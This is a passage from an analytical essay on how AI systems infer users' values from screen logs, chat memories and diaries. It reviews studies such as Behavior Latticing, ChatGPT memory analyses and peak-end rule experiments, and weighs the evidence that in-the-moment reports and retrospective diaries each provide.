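A log contains things that happened to a person as well as things they did. One participant's model inferred an interest from a phishing email with fairly high confidence, but the participant had only received the email and had no such interest.

### Behavior latticing

GUM finds related propositions partly by their wording, so it's good at connecting one ice cream recipe with another. But a motive can connect actions that have no words in common. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system to look for such connections. They call its results "insights", meaning inferences about a user's motivations. An insight must be accurate and have depth, which means explaining what the person does as well as describing it.

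The system begins with observations from one session, which can be a single chat or a day of computer use. A reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before answering) groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, then infers a motive for each group. Some observations end up in no group, and others belong to several. For example, a user who juggles administrative tasks may look overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra duties in her lab, but the same juggling looks more like procrastination if she also has a list of unfinished urgent work.

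The model then treats the insights from all the sessions as new evidence and repeats the process. A motive that appears in many settings is probably more informative about the person than one that appears once. Each final insight comes with the contexts it applies to and the evidence linking it to the original observations.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the ChatGPT history of a researcher they call Amy:

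| Layer | What the system has |
|---|---|
| Observation from one chat | Amy asks for a more theoretical rewrite of her paper, then tells ChatGPT to stick to refining because the new draft is "too pretentious". |
| Insight from that chat | She wants AI to speed up her writing, but this conflicts with her strong personal voice. |
| Insight across chats | When presenting academic work, she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. |

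Each step adds something. Amy didn't mention speed in that exchange, and the worry about how she seems to others appears only in the last row. That worry is plausible, but she may call the draft pretentious because she finds it false, regardless of who reads it. We could tell the difference if she wrote for a reviewer who loved difficult prose. She would still cut the pretension if she dislikes it, but could leave it in if her worry is seeming inaccessible.

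The wider groupings can reveal patterns across separate activities. Ordinary clustering software grouped Amy's messages about an air show because they shared a subject. Latticing grouped her notes on people's overreliance on AI with her question to ChatGPT about whether her results made sense and her request that Gemini turn her notes into prose. Together, these records show that she was relying on AI to study overreliance on AI, a pattern that no single screenshot shows and that a search for similar wording would probably miss.

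### What the ratings show

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days, then gave 174 ratings, from −3 to 3, of statements about themselves. Half the statements came from latticing and half from GUM. Latticing averaged higher on depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who they were (1.17 versus −0.37), but lower on accuracy (1.30 versus 1.72).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that latticing adds depth without sacrificing accuracy. The gain in depth is large, but the claim about accuracy is too strong. The drop in accuracy was not quite statistically significant on one test (p = 0.08) but was on another (p = 0.04), and a test with only nine people could easily miss a real loss. One would also expect some loss, since a guess about why someone does something can go wrong in more ways than a description of what they did.

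Some participants were impressed by the system's insights. One in the follow-up study said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of them. Another participant checked Instagram likes, rankings in programming contests and friends' salaries. The system connected these and inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew that he did all three but had never connected them.

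However, people tend to accept general descriptions, such as those in horoscopes, as strikingly true of themselves. One insight that participants called accurate was that someone puts off intellectually demanding tasks by constantly preparing for them. Eight of the nine raters were graduate students, and the ninth was a research assistant. Having each person rate insights about somebody else would help show how many of the others would have said it described them too.

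In the follow-up study, an agent called Dawn used the insights to help 12 other people with their work. Zhao and colleagues' software picked out tasks from a participant's last day of recording, such as writing a report, and found the two most relevant insights for each task. Dawn used these insights to propose actions, while a comparison agent used only facts about the task. Participants gave 140 ratings across 35 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's actions scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, and the comparison agent's scored 3.84. Both scored 4.87 for usefulness on the immediate task.

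When one student was writing a report on AI and social media, the comparison agent offered to outline it. Dawn offered to divide it into small tasks with scheduled breaks, because the system had inferred that the student switched between websites more when her work felt uncertain. Comparing these offers is a better test of an insight than asking whether it sounds true, because the insight has to improve the help. But small tasks and breaks would suit many students writing reports. Dawn's proposals would have to beat ones based on insights about another student to show that it had understood this student in particular.

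### A tension and the side a person favours

In the most instructive failure, the system inferred a harmful tension between a man's research and his cooking with friends. He briefly wondered whether he had a problem and whether his life was "in disarray because I cook too much". On reflection, he agreed that the two competed but not that this was bad.

The system had detected a real conflict, because time spent cooking can't be spent on research. But research also takes time away from cooking with friends. To call the cooking a problem, the system has to assume that research should take priority, and the log doesn't contain that premise.

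The premise may have come partly from the system's instructions, which ask for at least three insights per session and recommend looking for contradictions. A model with those instructions will find contradictions in almost anyone's week. The kind of record also matters. When Zhao and colleagues sorted 53 of the insights by theme, they found academic pressure, avoidance, task-switching and several other ways of struggling with work, but no theme of friendship or family. The insights would lean towards work anyway because the system had chosen them to help with tasks, but the record also came from laptops, where students do their work. If most of the evidence is about research, everything else can look like an interruption.

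One system might likewise infer from Hanne's log that late work is damaging her family life, while another might infer from the same hours that family duties keep interrupting her best work. An assistant acting on the first inference would keep her evenings free of work, and one acting on the second would move her father's appointments.

Some parts of a log are evidence of whether she favours her family or her work. If a client cancels a meeting at five, going straight home is some evidence that she favours her family, while opening another drawing is some evidence that she favours her work. What she gives up money or sleep to protect is better evidence than how she spends an ordinary evening. But she may open the drawing because she fears for her job, which illustrates the general argument that the same behaviour can fit different values.

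A system that described tensions but never took sides would not solve the problem. An assistant with no view of what would be better for Hanne will tend to help her do more of whatever she already does, including the things she wishes she did less. Zhao and colleagues therefore think that a system needs some sense of direction, but they recognise the risk of paternalism and want users to be able to correct it. Shaikh and colleagues jokingly disagree about whether an accurate model of Shaikh should help him cancel meetings with his advisors to make more ice cream. The advisors favour productivity, while Shaikh suspects that his true self would enjoy procrastinating. They all have the same evidence about him, but it doesn't settle which of these the model should support.

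The system's other notable failure was simpler. It observed one student only during spring break, and its insights described who she was that week, but she didn't recognise herself in them more generally. In experience-sampling terms, it had treated a value state as a value trait. Recording her in term time would probably correct this, but another year of recording the cook would only strengthen the system's mistaken inference that cooking and research compete.

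### Beyond the laptop

Participants in Shaikh and colleagues' study noticed how much of their lives the system did not record, and one wished it could also access her phone. In principle, it can use anything that a model can read. Shaikh gave his own GUM his exercise records and his phone's step counts, and it inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that he was prioritising a paper deadline over routine exercise. The step counts recorded less movement, but "prioritising" implies that he chose to exercise less. An injury could also have lowered the counts, as could leaving his phone on the desk.

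Wearable recorders could capture more of what a laptop misses. In *Mind Mapper* (2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite, Danry and colleagues use wearable devices and language models to find behavioural patterns in everyday conversations. First-person video, which developers also use to train systems that imitate people, would show what Hanne does at home and for how long, correcting the impression that she does little but design bridges.

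Audio recordings could also mislead a system in a new way. A recorder in her father's kitchen would capture the speech exercises, along with two cross voices, a sigh and perhaps a slammed cupboard. A system that inferred motives from tone of voice might conclude that she resents the exercises and wants to stop. Her tone is good evidence that she doesn't enjoy them but poor evidence that she would skip them if she could, and whether she comes back on Thursday is better evidence of that.

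### What commercial assistants store

Google's Gemini can already draw on a user's email, photos, YouTube activity and searches if the user turns the feature on. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that it may infer from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they go there only because they love their son. Gemini would have identified the activity correctly but, in Schwartz's scheme, mistaken benevolence for hedonism.

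*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists other known errors. Gemini may take concert tickets bought for a brother as a sign of the user's taste in music. It may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. A receipt is an unusually clear record, but it doesn't show who a purchase was for or whether the buyer regretted it.

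Gemini sometimes misses users' corrections. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini recommends a steakhouse. Missing a correction matters more than the original mistake because Google relies on corrections to fix the other errors.

OpenAI's ChatGPT has stored notes about its users, called memories, since 2024. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and donated them. For 96% of the memories, a keyword search found no request to remember anything in the message that triggered the memory. OpenAI's documentation allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, so the result is surprising mainly because users so rarely chose what to save.

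Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the memories, and it found psychological information in 52% of them. This category is broad. Of the psychological memories, 73% contained a "desire", which could be any preference, wish, aspiration or goal, from a taste in music to a longing to change one's life. Only 11% contained a "belief", the category that includes a person's values.

Most of the memories stayed fairly close to what users had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing something in the user's history, 14% as following from it logically, and 9% as having weak support or none. Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in users' text, but that figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history. The share is 47% when only the message that triggered the memory is counted. One weakly supported memory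 was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. That person probably does like Nirvana, but they may have been looking for a present, like the buyer of the concert tickets.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share of unrequested memories, 95%, in a larger set of 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They concentrated on health, and their examples show passing complaints recorded as lasting traits, as when a user asks about a cough and the memory describes someone with a persistent cough. ChatGPT could make the same mistake about values. If Hanne once asked for help turning down a client because her son was ill, ChatGPT might store a memory that she puts family before clients. Even though she did so that afternoon, the memory would be a poor guide to the other evenings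 in her log.

Both studies examined ChatGPT's older memory system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer one, in which a background process draws on many conversations at once and revises its memories over time. After a trip, for instance, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This should make outdated notes less common, and users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored. OpenAI tests whether the memory carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. A system could pass all three tests and still misread a person's motives, for example by booking the golfer's father a round for his birthday.

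The new system is also harder to study from outside. By September 2026, ChatGPT showed users the summary by default and hid the individual entries. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data that users can export also no longer included those entries, which Dash and colleagues had needed for their count.

### Other people in the log

A log of one person's life also records people who never agreed to it. Shaikh and colleagues try to filter out private material by having the system ask whom an observation concerns and whether the user would want to share it. Participants still flagged 7 of 180 propositions from their emails as violations of their privacy, and one was surprised to see friends named. The filter relies on the user's sharing habits, so the friends have no say. In the screen study, one participant loved a plan for moving house that drew on conversations with a roommate. Some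 participants soon forgot that the system was recording, and a roommate who never installed it has even less reason to remember. Stronger privacy protection can remove the evidence that a value-learning system needs. Dash and colleagues developed a tool that rewords questions to ChatGPT so that they reveal less about the person asking. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. The answer will probably be just as useful, but the rewording removes "I really need to", which was the best evidence of what the person wanted.

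## Are reports made in the moment better evidence than a diary written afterwards?

A system that needs information about how Hanne felt or what she was trying to do has to rely on her own reports, because a log doesn't show either. She can make them at the time, when her phone prompts her, or afterwards in her diary, and the two may conflict. One Sunday she spends two hours on speech exercises with her father. At ten past three she answers a prompt and reports that she is bored and irritated. Shortly before she leaves, he says "physiotherapist" correctly on the fourth attempt and they both laugh. At ten that night she writes in her diary, "Lovely afternoon with Dad."

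Both reports are honest, but the one made in the moment describes a single point in the afternoon, while the diary entry judges the whole two hours. How far a system should trust the diary entry depends on how memory turns those two hours into a single impression.

### The peak and the end

People tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern that psychologists call the peak-end rule. The length of the episode makes surprisingly little difference, which they call duration neglect. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an early experiment in which people read series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10. Someone else had supposedly given the ratings every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. Two of the series differed only in that one went on for five minutes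 longer:

| Ratings | Sum | Plain average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5.00 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

The second episode contains all the discomfort of the first and more, yet people judged it much less unpleasant. The plain average barely falls, so it doesn't easily explain such a large difference, but the average of peak and end falls by a quarter. Across all the series, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and adding duration accounted for only another 3%.

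Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose extra pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree, which most of them found less painful but still painful. The order of the two trials varied. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. They had been rating their discomfort continuously, which might have drawn their attention to the ending, but when the researchers repeated the experiment without these ratings, 24 of 37 people also chose the longer trial.

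The relief at the end seems to explain the preference. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the shorter one.

Just over half of the students knew that the longer trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with what they chose. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people have the information about duration and don't use it. If so, a diary app could ask Hanne how long the exercises took and get a reasonable answer, even though the length of the afternoon had little influence on her choice of the word "lovely".

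The same pattern appears in medicine. Patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination with a flexible camera, rated their pain every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, found that the patients' later judgements of total pain closely followed their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as particularly bad. The doctors and nurses in the room, who did not see the ratings, judged each patient's discomfort with the same bias, so the problem isn't limited to people recalling their own pain.

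Patients with a painful ending may also differ from the rest in other ways, which could explain these results. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, addressed this by changing the ending for a random half of 682 outpatients. They left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as somewhat less unpleasant and were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years. This shows that a changed memory can alter an important decision.

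### When the episode lasts a week

Unlike a minute in cold water, an afternoon or a holiday has several high points, and it may end with something as forgettable as a bus ride. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results from research on how people judge past experiences. Peak and end together had a correlation of 0.58 with the overall judgement, and duration had practically none. The peak-end effect held in all the conditions they examined. However, the plain average of every moment predicted people's judgements about equally well.

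That last result weakens the popular version of the rule, in which people remember only the peak and the end. On most days the peak, the end and the average rise and fall together, because a good day usually has a good best moment. A later rating can therefore correlate highly with the peak and the end even if the middle counted too. The cold-water experiment only partly settles the question. The extra 30 seconds were milder than the first 60, so they lowered the average discomfort of the longer trial as well as improving its ending. The students certainly weren't judging the trials by total pain, but they could have been using the average.

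The peak-end rule predicts judgements of holidays less well than judgements of laboratory experiences. In a 2008 study by Kemp, Burt and Furneaux, students sent in ratings of their happiness during a holiday and judged the whole holiday afterwards. The rule did not predict those judgements especially well, and the students' happiness during the most memorable or unusual 24 hours was a better predictor. One possible reason is that people spend the last day of a holiday packing and queueing.

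Hanne's diary is therefore likely to be a fair guide to how good her afternoons are on average, with some extra weight on whatever stood out. It doesn't reliably show how long she spent on things, since she could describe both 20 minutes and two hours of exercises as "lovely". An assistant that has to decide how much of Sunday to set aside for them will need measured times.

### A spring break, before, during and after

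The randomised trial suggests that people act on what they remember. *What to Do on Spring Break* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) compared memory with experience in the moment as guides to what people want next. It followed 41 American students through holidays of 4 to 11 days. Two weeks before the break, and again just before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy it and how strongly they would feel each of ten emotions. During the break, a handheld computer beeped at seven random times a day, and the students answered the same questions about how they felt at that moment. They answered again from memory a few days after the holiday and four weeks after it. Five weeks after the break, they rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

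The students remembered the holiday as more enjoyable than they had reported at the time, but they also remembered more sadness, worry and irritation. Their predictions had also overstated both the enjoyment and the unpleasant feelings. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people who look forward or back think of the notable events and leave out the neutral stretches between them.

Wirtz and colleagues used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each measure contributes once the others are taken into account, to find out what drove students' wish to go again. Only remembered experience contributed independently. Reports made during the holiday also predicted the wish to repeat it, but apparently only because they predicted the memory. So if two students remembered their trips equally fondly but one had been less happy on the beach, the analysis implies that both would be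 about equally keen to return. Students' expectations also affected what they remembered, over and above what had happened to them.

The result is striking because each student's holiday score averaged dozens of reports, which makes it much more reliable than a single questionnaire. But memory had an advantage too, because "I was satisfied with this vacation" and "I would take it again" are close to being the same question, and the students answered them only about a week apart. With 41 people, the study could also have missed a modest direct effect of experience. And the students only stated a wish to go again, which Wirtz and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as booking another trip.

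Hanne's answers to the prompts better describe how her afternoon felt, but her diary probably better predicts whether she will want to go again next Sunday. This makes it hard to decide which record a learning system should rely on. An assistant that relied on the prompts might suggest shorter visits, while one that relied on the diary would not suggest a change.

Kahneman and colleagues would trust the reports made in the moment more, at least for pain. They call the choice of the longer trial a mistake, and doubt that anyone who had finished 60 seconds in the water would choose 30 seconds more over a dry towel. Most of the students also wrongly believed that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. But telling people the facts about their own experience may not change what they want. Wirtz and colleagues mention a later report by Kahneman that people still preferred to repeat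 the trial they remembered as less painful, even after researchers had explained the difference.

It is less clear that Hanne made a mistake, because she doesn't visit her father for enjoyment. "Lovely" is mostly wrong as a description of how the two hours felt, but if she means that she is glad she went, her boredom at ten past three doesn't contradict it. Wirtz and colleagues cite a study of cyclists on a three-week tour of California, who complained at the time of rain, exhaustion and dull companions and later gave much rosier accounts. They may have forgotten the rain, and they may also have been proud of finishing, which they couldn't have been during the trip.

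### Late entries and false times

So far, we have assumed that Hanne writes each diary entry on the evening it describes. Researchers who relied on paper diaries used to assume much the same about their participants. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) tested this with people in chronic pain, who had to record their pain three times a day for 21 days. Some used paper cards in a binder with a hidden sensor that registered when they opened it. Others used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry.

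The paper group handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, each marked with a time within 15 minutes of the assigned one. The sensor showed that they had kept to the schedule for 11%. A typical participant therefore handed in about 57 of 63 entries and wrote about 7 of them when they were due. On 32% of days, participants never opened the binder, but they handed in more than 90% of the cards for those days.

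The sensor can't show that most of the cards were invented. Someone who fills in Monday's cards on Wednesday may remember Monday's pain fairly well. Those ratings are late and open to distortion by memory, but they aren't necessarily false. The time on the card is certainly false, because the person wrote it to look punctual. A participant could also fill in Thursday's cards on Wednesday, and then the ratings would be guesses. A finished card looks the same in all these cases, so a researcher who has only the paper can't tell a careful recollection from a guess.

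The electronic group kept to the schedule 94% of the time. Time stamps alone probably don't explain this, because the device also had features designed to make people comply. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* compares the paper diary with the electronic one as a whole, so it doesn't show which feature improved compliance.

A time stamp can also show that an entry is late without making people more punctual. In *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations*, 34 people with Parkinson's disease used an electronic diary to report their condition for every half hour of six days. Eighteen of them rarely missed an entry but were about an hour late on average. Another 15 were more than four hours late on average and missed about a quarter of their entries. They filled in their hours of sleep after waking, which may account for part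 of the delay. These diaries may not have been much more punctual than paper ones, but a researcher could see how late each entry was and decide how far to trust it.

Hanne makes no secret of writing her diary at ten about an afternoon that ended at five, so any reader can allow for the delay. Her entries could mislead if she fell behind and wrote up Monday to Thursday in one sitting, with a date above each entry. If she had argued furiously with her sister on Thursday, she might describe their phone call on Monday as tense, and a system would conclude that the two had been at odds all week. Nobody could tell from a notebook that the entries were written late. In an app, the file's history would show it, as long as the system used the time of writing as well as the date Hanne had typed.

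### Value traits and value states

Most prompts ask about feelings, so the answers are good evidence of enjoyment but only indirect evidence of values. But a prompt can also ask about values. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) did this by separating value traits (how important a value is to someone in general) from value states (how important it is during one activity).

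Skimina and colleagues offer a hypothesis, for others to test, about how the two are connected. Something in a situation brings a value to mind, as a wet road does with safety. How strongly the person feels it depends on the trait, so a driver who cares a great deal about safety feels it more than other drivers do. The feeling then affects what they do, and they slow down. Skimina and colleagues also point out that an activity can produce a value state that played no part in starting it. People may go to church out of tradition and, while praying, start thinking about the people they love.

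Their first study looked at traits. They gave 703 Polish adults the 57-portrait questionnaire and asked how often each person had done each of 209 everyday activities in the past year. Most correlations between values and activities were weak. The strongest included 0.37 between tradition and following religious programmes on radio or television, 0.32 between self-direction of thought and buying books, and 0.26 between hedonism and getting drunk. Keeping a diary had a correlation of 0.22 with self-direction of thought, so people who keep diaries may differ a little in their values from those who don't.

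Skimina and colleagues then combined the ten activities most closely linked to each value, which raised the correlations to between 0.25 and 0.45. Combining many acts is a sensible way to detect a weak tendency, but these correlations are inflated because the researchers picked the ten activities from the same data. In a sample of 703, even a value unrelated to all 209 activities would, by chance, have an average correlation of about 0.09 with its ten best. If those ten were unrelated to one another, their combined correlation with the value would be nearly 0.3. The 0.45 for tradition and for self-direction of thought is clearly more than chance, but the 0.31 for caring about family and friends may not be. Skimina and colleagues themselves see no clear pattern there, and the list included almost nothing that people do for their family.

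The second study measured states by sending 374 mostly young Polish adults seven prompts a day for seven days, at random times between 9.30 in the morning and 9.30 at night. Each prompt asked what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. It then asked them to rate, from 1 to 4, how important nine things had been to them during the activity. For example, "enjoy yourself" stood for hedonism and "avoid danger" for security.

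The participants reported 13,873 activities, and Skimina and colleagues analysed 9,416 that people had chosen freely. For each value, the researchers counted how often people were doing each kind of activity when that value was unusually important. The table gives some of the results.

| Activity | Value most often unusually important | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Hedonism, 49% | Stimulation, 16% |
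| Travelling by car, bus, train or plane | Security, 44% | Universalism, 14% |
| Preparing for school | Achievement, 43% | Universalism, 14% |
| Cleaning and laundry | Benevolence, 36% | Conformity, 19% |
| Cooking | Benevolence, 27% | Power, 18% |
| Working | Universalism, 36% | Conformity, 21% |
| Sleeping | Power, 49% | Hedonism, 18% |

The 49% for television means that when any value was unusually important to someone watching television, that value was hedonism in 49% of cases. It doesn't mean that people watched for pleasure half the time, because the table leaves out the times when no value was unusually important to the viewer. These percentages are also not correlations, so comparing them with the first study's correlations of 0.25 to 0.45 can't show which links were larger.

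Some rows are odd because of how the prompts were worded. Sleep is linked to power, though few people sleep to gain power, because the prompt for power asked how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself", and a good night's sleep is an advantage. The prompt for universalism, which asked about helping "someone you did not know", had a similar problem. Skimina and colleagues suspect that people took it partly to mean doing what was expected of them at work. A simpler explanation for some of these answers is that waiters and nurses do spend the day helping strangers. Either way, a system that took the answers at face value would credit people with values they had not expressed.

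The household rows are the most useful for someone like Hanne. A log that recorded her cooking would contain nothing about why she cooks, and she wouldn't mention it in her diary. If asked at the stove, she might well say that she is helping people she cares about. Similarly, if she were asked at 9.40 on a late evening at her laptop how important it was just then to be better than others, to enjoy herself or to do what someone else expected, her answer would help to separate explanations that her log cannot. It wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because in 14 of the 17 most common categories of activity, people gave high importance to two or more values. Sometimes the values were from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, as when some people linked their work to achievement and others to meeting someone else's expectations.

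If a system averaged Hanne's value states over a month to estimate her value traits, the result would depend on where she spends her time as well as on what she cares about. She works 55 hours a week, so many of the prompts will reach her at her desk, where a client's expectations matter and her children are not in the room. Anyone with her job would score high on conformity and low on benevolence. It would be fairer to compare her with other people in the same situation, or to look at which values stay important to her across situations.

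One day of this kind of evidence is not very useful. In *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, Kesberg and Keller (2018) tested whether the values of 238 Americans and Germans affected how they saw the situations in their day. Participants went back over a recent day one episode at a time, a method between a diary and a prompt. People who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and people who valued benevolence or universalism reported fewer, but Kesberg and Keller found no clear pattern overall.

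### What prompts repair and what they miss

People rely much less on memory when they answer prompts in the moment. Their answers include the neutral stretches that they leave out when they look back. Because prompts arrive at random, they also represent long episodes in proportion to their length. A prompt is much more likely to arrive during two hours of speech exercises than during the minute of laughter at the end. A month of prompts is better evidence than Hanne's diary of how her weeks actually feel, or of which values are on her mind while she does ordinary things.

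Reports made in the moment are better evidence only for the moments they cover, though. Skimina and colleagues' 374 participants reported 13,873 activities, about 76% of the 18,326 they would have reported if they had answered every prompt. Technical faults explain some of the gap. The rest matters more because people don't ignore prompts at random. *What Can We Learn from One Million Completed Daily Questionnaires*, which examined patients' answers in clinical research, found that people answered less often as time went on, in the evening, and on days off. Hanne spends her evenings and days off with her children and her father. If she answers as the patients did, her reports will make work look like a larger part of her life than it is. A schedule of prompts that ran from 9.30 a.m. to 9.30 p.m. would also miss her seven o'clock swims and her last email to a client. Answering prompts may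 also change the behaviour being recorded, as keeping any record can.

Reports made in the moment are more likely to miss rare events. Skimina and colleagues left tradition out of their prompts because they assumed that people seldom act on it in daily life. In their other study, which asked about a whole year, tradition was among the values most strongly linked to behaviour. Both can be true, because a holy day or a family wedding may come only once a year and still be what a person would least like to give up. A given week has about a 2% chance of including such a day. A diary doesn't have this problem, because people tend to write about unusual days.

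Skimina and colleagues also set aside the 4,254 activities that people described as imposed on them by somebody else or circumstances, reasoning that these don't reflect a person's true values. That is reasonable for a compulsory lecture, but in Hanne's case it would lose important evidence of what she values. Her father's stroke imposed the speech exercises on her. If her phone asked whether she could "either do or not do it", she might honestly answer no, but only because she would never consider leaving him to do them alone.

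Reports made in the moment can miss long projects for another reason. Hanne may spend three years on a bridge, and at almost any prompt in those years she will be checking a drawing, waiting for a file to load or answering an email about drainage. If asked how important it is at that moment to be better at something than others are, she will probably say not very. The bridge matters a great deal to her, but hardly any of these tasks looks like building a bridge. She is more likely to write about it in her diary on the evening it opens, after driving her father across.

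## Who is a diary written for, and how does that change the values it shows?

On the evening the bridge opens, Hanne writes two paragraphs in her diary about her father's face as they drove across. She leaves out her argument with a contractor at the ceremony, although she remembers it well. A diarist can only record what she remembers, but she also chooses what to include, based partly on who she thinks will read it. One of Hanne's children might read it years from now, and Hanne herself almost certainly will.

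### Sincere and cynical performances

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday life to theatre. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), excerpted in *Extracts from Erving Goffman*, he describes how people guide the impressions others form of them and adapt their own part to whoever else is present. This self-presentation doesn't require lying. Hanne talks to a client about loads and deadlines and to her sister about their father's lunch, and she may be sincere in both conversations.

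Goffman also distinguishes sincere performers, who are "fully taken in" by their own performance, from cynical ones, who don't believe it and don't ultimately care what the audience believes. Cynical performers aren't always selfish. One of his examples is a shoe clerk who sells a customer a shoe that fits but tells her it is the size she wants to hear. Hanne does something similar when she texts her father after a bad week that his speech is coming on well. Her message is good evidence that she cares about him, though it is poor evidence of what she thinks about his speech.

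Exaggeration in a diary is harder for a learning system to deal with when the writer believes it. Suppose Hanne makes herself sound more devoted because her children may read her diary. If she knows she is exaggerating, she might answer differently when her assistant asks her in private. But if she has convinced herself, she will give the same account in the diary, in a values questionnaire and when the assistant asks her to confirm its conclusions. The three accounts would agree because they share the same mistake, and the system would need evidence of what she does to discover it.

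### Why people say they keep diaries

A private diary usually has a purpose, and sometimes the writer states it. In *Do LLMs Understand Why We Write Diaries?*, Goloviznina, Sergeev and colleagues (2025) searched 38,332 diary entries for such statements. The entries, written in Russian by 247 people between 1922 and 1929, came from Prozhito, a digital archive of personal diaries. Three language models and a keyword search picked out 460 entries that might give a reason for keeping a diary, and human readers confirmed that 170 of them did.

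That is fewer than one entry in 200. The models may have missed some, but a system reading an ordinary diary will mostly have to guess the diary's purpose.

GPT-4o sorted the purposes it had found into 13 groups, among them self-analysis, emotional release, personal growth, recording daily events and overcoming boredom. Three groups concerned memory: keeping memories for oneself, preserving them for others, and preserving the memory of other people. Anyone who writes to leave memories for others has a reader in mind, even if nobody reads the diary for decades.

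Purposes varied with age and sex. Writers over 60 gave only memory-related reasons, while those under 17 concentrated on self-analysis. Women more often mentioned emotional release, and men more often mentioned keeping memories for themselves. But these comparisons rest on 109 purposes, and some differences are small. Keeping memories for oneself accounted for 14 of the men's 67 purposes and 6 of the women's 42, so three more mentions by women would have closed the gap.

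The archive also over-represents diaries that someone was willing to show. Prozhito needs permission from the author or the heirs, and authors or editors may have revised the text before publication. Men wrote more than five times as many of the entries as women did, and experts cited by Goloviznina and colleagues suggest this is partly because women destroyed their diaries. If people are most likely to destroy their most private diaries, the surviving ones will make diarists in general seem more aware of a reader than they are.

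### How a purpose selects what goes in

Goloviznina and colleagues warn that a diarist may want to distort events, but they did not measure how a writer's purpose changes a diary's content. Even if a diarist describes each event accurately, their purpose can affect which events they record.

Suppose Hanne keeps her diary to let off steam. She and her sister speak on the phone 240 times in a year, and 36 of the calls go badly. She writes about two in three of the bad calls and one in 17 of the good ones:

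| | Calls | Share she writes about | Diary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad calls | 36 | 2/3 | 24 |
| Good calls | 204 | 1/17 | 12 |

Every entry is accurate, but two-thirds of them describe a bad call, when only 15% of the calls were bad. A system that counted entries would infer that Hanne gets on badly with her sister and might give their relationship less weight than she would. If it had the rates at which she writes about each kind of call, it could recover the true numbers by dividing (24 ÷ 2/3 = 36 bad calls, and 12 ÷ 1/17 = 204 other calls), but it usually won't have those rates. Her phone's call log would at least supply the total of 240, which is enough to show that the diary leaves out most of the calls.

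A diary kept for self-improvement similarly overstates aspiration. Hanne resolves four times in a month to be home by six because she keeps failing to do it. A colleague who leaves at half past five every day has no reason to write a resolution about it, though he may care about his evenings just as much. The number of resolutions therefore measures the gap between what Hanne does and what she thinks she should do. The repetition is still evidence of a value, since people don't often make the same resolution four times about something they don't care about. But she may have taken her idea of what she should do from someone else, such as the reader she imagines.

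### One person in several conversations

A diary has one writer and, at most, a vague reader. Chats have definite readers, which makes it easier to measure how the audience changes the values a person expresses. Earlier systems combined a person's messages into one value profile, but *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) makes a separate profile for each relationship. The paper uses the term "demonstrated values" for the values a person expresses in a particular relationship, and it doesn't treat any profile as more authentic than the others.

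The user uploads chat histories from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, and the software replaces the names with neutral labels. It starts a new conversation wherever the messages stop for more than two hours. A language model then reads each conversation and rates the user on each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 (rejects the value or acts against it) to 5 (strongly expresses it).

If a conversation has no evidence about a value, the model outputs "no data" and the software leaves that value out of the calculation. When Koo and colleagues tried the system without this option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study had complained of the same error. The option matters most for values that rarely come up, such as tradition, which the model could rate in only 18% of conversations, compared with more than 94% for self-direction.

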